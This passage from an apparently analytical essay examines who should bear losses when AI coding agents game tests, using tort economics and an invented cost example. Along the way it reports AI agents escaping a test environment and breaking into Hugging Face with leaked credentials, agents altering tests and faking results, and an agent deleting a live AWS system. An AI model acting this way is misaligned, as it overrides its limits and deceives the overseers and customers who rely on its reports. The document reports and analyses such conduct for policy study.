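- On 10 and 11 July, agents used leaked credentials and a malicious dataset to break into Hugging Face.

The dates in May and June are for the agents' actions and don't show when anyone at OpenAI learned of them. The decision to take the tool offline is better evidence of knowledge, because it suggests that someone knew of at least part of the problem before the tests resumed. The same argument could be made against a deployer that caught its agent altering tests, corrected one file and let the agent continue.

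LASST also cites METR's finding that some agents, in their reasoning, described their conduct as "out of scope and unethical". The law is unsettled on whether a court would treat such reasoning as the company's own knowledge. California's ban on blaming the AI prevents OpenAI from using the agents' autonomy as a defence, but it doesn't establish that a company knows whatever its agents have written down.

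The case could also end without a ruling on knowledge, because LASST must show that it suffered a loss itself. LASST says its staff diverted dozens of hours to briefing regulators and others about the attack. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack "a serious incident" but says the lawsuit is "completely without merit". The court appears not to have ruled as of early December 2026.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, brought a separate case on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. It alleges that the company "ignored or missed signs" of the escape, wording that covers both knowledge and carelessness. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports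 that Bonta also accuses OpenAI of developing models that "cheat on tasks", and cites the company's published research on the difficulty of supervising more capable models. An OpenAI spokesperson told Boone that the suit seems to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

According to Bonta's complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but answered the state's subpoenas with little beyond public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If that is accurate, even a state government can struggle to get the records it wants from a vendor, and a small business would have far less money and legal power to pursue them.

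## Whether the costs reach those who could prevent the harm

A claimant who can prove exactly how an agent gamed a test may still recover only part of the loss. The invoicing firm's liability cap would limit what the wholesaler could recover, and the vendor's cap would limit what the firm could recover in turn. These caps also affect future failures, because a company that expects to pay for little of the harm has little reason to spend money preventing it. Economists have studied this problem since the 1960s, and their models help show which rules would lead vendors and deployers to take more care.

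### Which party should pay

Calabresi wanted to put the cost of an accident on the cheapest cost avoider. In *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, Hirschoff and Calabresi (1972) turned that idea into a test for courts. The court decides which party was better placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them and to act on that comparison, then makes that party pay for the accidents. Learned Hand's formula instead requires the court to make the comparison itself and decide whether a precaution was worth its cost.

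The test is hard to apply to gaming because the vendor knows what better training would cost, while the deployer knows how much a failure could cost.

Both can also take precautions. Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) analyses this situation using drivers and pedestrians. A negligence rule makes drivers careful but gives them no reason to drive less. If drivers must pay unless the pedestrian was careless, both groups take care and drivers drive the right amount, but pedestrians walk too much. Shavell proved that no liability rule leads both groups to choose the right levels of care and activity, because each would have to bear the whole loss.

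The number of changes a firm lets a coding agent make is the equivalent of miles driven. Shavell assumed that courts can recognise reasonable care, that lawsuits cost nothing and that nobody uses a contract to avoid the liability rule. The last assumption is false for AI vendors.

### An invented example with 10,000 deployers

The figures in this example are invented. One vendor supplies a coding agent to 10,000 deployers, and each deployer has the agent make 1,000 changes a year. The agent games a check in 1 per cent of them. One in ten of the gamed changes passes review, and one in twenty of those causes a loss of $200,000. The expected loss per deployer each year is

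1,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.05 × $200,000 = $10,000

The vendor can halve the harm by spending $500 per deployer on improving the agent's training. Each deployer can remove 80 per cent of whatever remains by spending $3,000 on protected tests and closer review.

| Who takes precautions | Cost of precautions | Remaining expected loss | Total per deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
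| Vendor only | $500 | $5,000 | $5,500 |
| Deployer only | $3,000 | $2,000 | $5,000 |
| Both | $3,500 | $1,000 | $4,500 |

It would be best for both the vendor and the deployer to act. But suppose the vendor bears none of the loss and the deployer bears a quarter, with customers and third parties bearing the rest. A deployer that does nothing expects to pay $2,500. Precautions would cost it $3,000, and it would still expect to pay $500 of the remaining loss, so it does nothing. The vendor would spend $500 and save nothing, so it doesn't act either. The total cost stays at $10,000 per deployer, or $100 million a year.

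Even a quarter may be too high. In the earlier invoicing example, the firm bore about 9 per cent of the total loss and the vendor less than 3 per cent.

### What each rule would achieve

If the deployer paid for the whole loss, it would spend $3,000 to save $8,000. The vendor would still do nothing, and the total cost would fall to $5,000. If the vendor paid for the whole loss, it would spend $500 and the deployer would do nothing, for a total cost of $5,500.

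With these numbers, no fixed split of the loss would give both the vendor and the deployers enough reason to act. Once the deployers take precautions, the vendor's improvement prevents only another $1,000 of losses, so the vendor would need to bear more than half of them before the improvement is worth its $500 cost. Once the vendor has acted, the deployers' precautions prevent $4,000 of losses and cost $3,000, so the deployers would need to bear more than three-quarters. The two shares would have to add up to more than 125 per cent.

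A rule based on care could avoid this difficulty by making the vendor pay unless the deployer had skipped a reasonable precaution, in which case the deployer would pay. A deployer that skipped the precaution would face at least $5,000 of expected losses, so deployers would spend the $3,000 to take it. The vendor would still face $2,000 of expected losses from careful deployers, so it would spend $500 to halve them.

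| Rule | Vendor acts? | Deployer acts? | Total per deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor pays nothing, deployer pays a quarter | No | No | $10,000 |
| Deployer pays everything | No | Yes | $5,000 |
| Vendor pays everything | Yes | No | $5,500 |
| Vendor pays 60%, deployer pays 40% | Yes | No | $5,500 |
| Vendor pays unless the deployer was careless | Yes | Yes | $4,500 |
| Each pays only if it was careless | Yes | Yes | $4,500 |

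The last two rules produce the same precautions but differ in who bears the remaining $1,000. If the vendor pays it, the price of the agent rises and deployers have a reason to use the agent a little less. If customers bear it, the price of the agent understates its full cost.

Both of these rules depend on a court's ability to tell whether a company was careful. Fines can avoid this requirement. If the deployer compensated the customer in full and the vendor also paid the government a fine of the same size, each would pay the full amount of the loss, so both would act to prevent it. Shavell notes that combining a liability rule with a tax can achieve what liability alone can't.

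Making either the vendor or the deployer pay in full for the harm achieves most of the possible saving. Compared with taking no precautions, the best outcome saves $5,500 per deployer, full deployer liability saves $5,000, and full vendor liability saves $4,500. In this example, which company pays matters much less than whether anyone who could prevent the harm has to pay for it.

### Bargaining around the rule

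Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that if people could bargain without cost, they would reach an efficient arrangement whichever of them the law made responsible. In the example, a deployer that bears only a quarter of the loss would save $1,250 a year if the vendor halved the rate of gaming, and the improvement costs $500. The vendor could make the improvement, raise its price by $800, and leave both better off.

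Coase was mainly interested in what happens when bargaining is costly, as it is here. A deployer that pays extra for an agent that games fewer tests can't easily tell whether it got one. It would need about 300 trials without any gaming to be confident that the rate was below 1 per cent, as calculated earlier. The improvement also goes into a model that all 10,000 deployers use, so each would prefer the others to pay for it. Customers have the most to gain from a bargain, since they bear most of the loss, but many don't know that an agent wrote their software.

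A large customer can overcome some of these problems. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic relies on a small number of customers, including Microsoft and SpaceX, for a large part of its revenue. A buyer of that size could demand test results or a better contract. Smaller deployers using the same model would benefit from any improvement in its training, but not from the large buyer's contract.

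### Companies that can't pay or never face a claim

Making a company liable does less to prevent harm if the company can't pay. Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) uses "judgment proof" to describe people and firms whose assets and insurance don't cover what they legally owe. A company with $40,000 loses at most $40,000 whether the harm is $200,000 or $2 million, so it has too little reason to prevent the larger harm.

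In the invented example, a deployer's precautions reduce its yearly chance of a loss from 5 per cent to 1 per cent if the vendor does nothing. A fully liable deployer with $40,000 would save 0.04 × $40,000 = $1,600 on average, so it would not spend $3,000 on the precautions. It would do so only if it had more than $75,000 at risk. A liability cap has the same effect as a lack of money. With a cap of $30,000, like the invoicing firm's, even a rich deployer would save only $1,200 on average.

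Requiring deployers to carry insurance might help. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) concludes that such requirements tend to improve incentives when insurers can observe how careful their customers are, and weaken them otherwise. If an insurer charged $2,000 to a deployer with protected tests and $10,000 to one without, the second could save $8,000 on insurance by protecting its tests. An insurer that could not tell them apart would charge both the same, and neither would have a financial reason to protect its tests. Shavell adds that these requirements can keep firms with few assets out of worthwhile activities. A florist, for example, might have to give up an agent-written ordering system because the insurance cost more than the system saved.

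It is also possible that nobody makes a claim. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan's *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* separates this problem from insolvency, which earlier writers often treated as the same thing. The difference matters for gaming because a customer may never discover that an invoice was short. If three in four customers never notice or never sue, a deployer with unlimited money and no liability cap still bears only a quarter of the loss. Compulsory insurance doesn't help, because the insurer doesn't pay for claims that nobody makes. Courts could in theory award four times the loss to the customer who does sue, but American courts generally don't award punitive damages for breach of contract.

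The leading vendors could probably pay damages for ordinary business losses. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion, more than a thousand times the yearly losses in the example. A small tool maker or the developer of a free model might have almost no money to pay damages.

### Reputation and competition between vendors

A vendor that pays no damages can still lose customers. If each deployer in the example pays $1,000 a month and half of that is profit, the vendor makes $6,000 a year in profit from each. Spending $500 per deployer on better training is then worthwhile if it prevents the loss of more than one deployer in twelve. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic has committed to billions of dollars of computing costs while its customers can leave at any time.

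Competition pushes vendors to make safer products only if customers can tell which vendor is safer. Shavell (1980) gives the example of food poisoning in restaurants. If diners know each restaurant's record, a dirty one loses business and the law hardly needs to intervene. If they know only the average risk, a restaurant that pays for a cleaner kitchen can't charge more for its meals, so none has a reason to clean up. Shavell concludes that in such a market, courts should not let sellers escape liability by arguing that customers accepted the risk. This is a good answer to vendors who argue that deployers accepted the risk by agreeing to their terms.

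Until recently, buyers of coding agents, much like the diners who knew only the average, had little way to tell vendors apart. Anthropic told investors that a serious incident involving any company's advanced AI could damage the whole industry's reputation, Ortutay reports. A shared reputation gives each vendor less reason to improve, because vendors share the blame for one another's failures. Gray Swan's comparison now lets buyers distinguish between vendors, but it is too new to show whether the worst performers will lose customers.

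Vendors have already reduced gaming without being liable for it. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated far less than Opus 5 in Gray Swan's test, although Anthropic's contracts protected it from nearly all of its customers' losses. Concern for its reputation may explain part of this, but an agent that fakes its results is also less useful, and a vendor that uses the agent to write its own software is harmed directly by its gaming. In March 2026, Anthropic said that AI generated 70 to 90 per cent of its code (Nolan, 2026, *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*). It has since warned investors that misbehaviour by its models could introduce vulnerabilities into its own systems (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

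Competition can also work against safety. Anthropic warns in its IPO filing that extra safety testing could affect its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will not slow development unless the rest of the industry does. Liability that applied to every vendor would ease this pressure, because a company that spent more on testing would not be the only one doing so.

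### Amazon's outages

Amazon is both the vendor and a deployer of a coding agent called Kiro. In February 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that engineers had let Kiro change a live system at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, in December 2025. The agent reportedly deleted and recreated the system, causing a 13-hour outage. The newspaper also reported that Amazon's AI tools had been involved in a second incident.

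Amazon blamed "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and said the same thing could have happened with any tool or with none. It said the outage affected only a service that shows customers their costs, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". The Decoder reports that Amazon had told Reuters the other incident did not involve a "customer facing AWS service", so the dispute may partly be about what counts as affecting AWS.

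Amazon then added safeguards, including mandatory review by a colleague before anyone gets access to live systems. This fits the example, since the company that bore the cost of a failure took a precaution. But liability can't have been the main reason, because by Amazon's account the outage did little harm to customers. Amazon said it added the safeguards because it insists on learning from its operational experience.

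Amazon's explanation also shows how a vendor might respond to a customer with the same problem. Amazon said that Kiro by default asks for permission before it acts and that users decide what it may do, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*. That is a reasonable point about access controls, but it is also the explanation most favourable to a company that sells the tool, and outsiders don't have the records to check it.

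Outages on Amazon's shopping website and app led to a second dispute in March. CNBC and the *Financial Times* saw internal documents that listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents". Nolan wrote that month that, according to CNBC, someone removed the reference before a meeting about the outages. Amazon said that the meeting was a regular weekly one, that only one incident had involved AI, and that AI had not caused it. An Amazon engineer told Nolan that people were becoming so reliant on AI that they had essentially stopped reviewing code.

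If the engineer is right, costs that reach a company may not reach the people who make its decisions. David Loker of CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, told Nolan that companies can easily measure how much more code they produce with AI but struggle to measure what happens afterwards. A manager whose bonus depends on finished features has a reason to approve an agent's work quickly, even if the company later pays for the failures.

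These accounts are evidence of how a deployer responds to failures in general, but none describes an agent gaming a check. Amazon is also an unusual deployer because it could change both the agent and the rules for using it, which a business that had bought Kiro could not have done.

### What Anthropic told investors

A company that sells shares to the American public must disclose the risks to its business. In the prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic said that customers and users might bring claims over the actions of rogue agents and that the legal framework was uncertain, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026). Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* reports that the company warned that the liability caps in its contracts may not be "enforceable or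 adequate" against such claims. Anthropic also said it was unclear whether the law would treat an agent's actions as a product, a service or something else.

The vendor that relies on these caps therefore doubts that they will always hold. In the invented example, even a small doubt would lead it to pay for the improvement if deployers do nothing. The improvement would then cost $500 and prevent $5,000 of losses, so the vendor would pay for it if it expected to bear more than 10 per cent of the losses. If deployers are already careful, it would need to expect to bear more than half.

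The disclosure doesn't show what share Anthropic expects to bear. The filing has more than 90 pages of risk factors. Lawyers write these partly to protect a company from shareholders who might later complain that it hid something, so they tend to include anything that could go wrong.

Anthropic's experience with copyright suggests what happens when costs reach a vendor. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, notes that the company's insurance did not fully cover a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Infringement is also the risk for which Anthropic offers business customers an uncapped indemnity. No claim over defective code appears to have cost a vendor a comparable amount.

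Very large losses could exceed even a rich vendor's ability to pay. In October, Nolan reported Anthropic's warning that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. That would be a judgment-proof problem on a much larger scale, but it has little relevance to smaller losses such as a $200,000 invoicing error.

Regulators have not settled who is liable either. In September 2026 Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, rejected the idea that agents "break loose" by themselves and suggested that the developers or users who instruct them would be liable. The Free Press Journal reports that he also asked whether an innocent user should be responsible when a tool does something unforeseen. A deployer that relied on a falsified test could argue that it was an innocent user.

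### Whether liability and insurance have changed behaviour

No published study seems to have measured whether liability makes software safer. Software companies have so rarely had to pay for defects that researchers have little to compare. The best evidence comes from other fields and is mixed.

*The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) found that preventable harm to hospital patients rose in American states that capped medical malpractice damages in the mid-2000s, compared with other states. This suggests that the threat of damages had made hospitals more careful. *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (Kessler and McClellan, 1996) found that limits on malpractice liability reduced hospital spending on elderly heart patients without making their outcomes substantially worse. Some of the precautions that doctors took to avoid lawsuits had apparently done little for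 patients. Deployers might likewise respond to liability by producing paperwork instead of better tests.

Most American states passed laws in the 2000s that required companies to tell people when a breach exposed their data. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, estimated that these laws reduced identity theft from breaches by about 6 per cent. A law that required deployers to report gamed tests might have a similarly modest effect, but companies could report only the cases they noticed.

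Arguments for insurance often rely on the example of cars. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) points out that car insurers give advice and discounts to safer drivers, and suggests that insurers could encourage AI developers to be safer in the same way. It recommends strict liability for some AI harms and compulsory insurance for some uses. However, Cohen and Dehejia (2004) found that compulsory car insurance increased American traffic deaths between 1970 and 1998, probably because insured drivers took less care. Deaths also rose where states made drivers less liable for accidents.

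These results fit Shavell's condition about what an insurer can observe. Car insurers in those years mostly saw a driver's past accidents and tickets, not how they drove. An insurer of coding agents could see much more if deployers gave it access to their version history, which records every altered test.

Cyber insurers have had similar opportunities, with limited results. *Cyber Insurance and the Cyber Security Challenge* (2021), from the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, concluded that insurance had improved companies' security less than policymakers had hoped. After ransomware attacks caused heavy losses, many insurers began refusing to cover businesses that didn't use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. Insurers could easily check for that precaution, and it was clearly worth the cost. They could also easily check whether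 test files are locked, and locking them is probably worth the cost too. It is much harder for them to check whether a reviewer reads an agent's code properly.

The new European product liability rules could eventually provide more direct evidence, at least for harm to consumers. Researchers could compare countries that adopted the rules on time with those that adopted them late. But a vendor usually sells the same model everywhere, so an improvement made because of German law would also reach customers in Spain and would not show up in the comparison.

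### Assumptions that would reverse the result

The conclusions from the invented example depend heavily on its numbers. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Result |
|---|---|
| The deployer's precautions cost less than $2,000 | The deployer acts even if it bears only a quarter of the loss |
| The expected loss per deployer is more than $15,000 | The deployer acts even if it bears only a quarter of the loss |
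| The vendor's improvement costs more than $1,000 per deployer | It is best for only the deployer to act |
| The deployer's precautions cost more than $4,000 | It is best for only the vendor to act |
| The vendor's improvement removes more than 62.5% of the loss | It is best for only the vendor to act |

Several of these changes are realistic. A firm with its own engineers could probably lock its test files for much less than $2,000 a year, in which case it already has a reason to. A maker of hospital software faces losses far above $15,000. The result that neither party acts therefore applies best to small businesses with modest losses, and to precautions, such as careful human review, that take a lot of staff time.

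The last change would favour vendor liability. The improvement from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 cut cheating by about 71 per cent in Gray Swan's test. Nobody outside Anthropic knows what that improvement cost, but if the vendor's $500 bought a reduction that large, only $2,900 of expected loss would remain, and a deployer would have to spend $3,000 to save about $2,300.

The example also depends on deployers reviewing an agent's work just as carefully after the agent improves. If they relaxed, so that one in five gamed changes passed review instead of one in ten, the expected loss would return to $10,000 and the vendor would have spent its $500 for nothing. Critics of full vendor liability fear this kind of carelessness.

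Making the vendor pay unless the deployer was careless would avoid that problem only if courts could usually identify careless deployers. Once the vendor has improved its agent, a careless deployer would expect to lose $5,000 if courts always caught it. If courts missed more than 40 per cent of careless deployers, the expected loss would fall below the $3,000 cost of precautions, and deployers would stop taking them. That failure rate is quite possible when an agent's session logs may disappear after 30 days.
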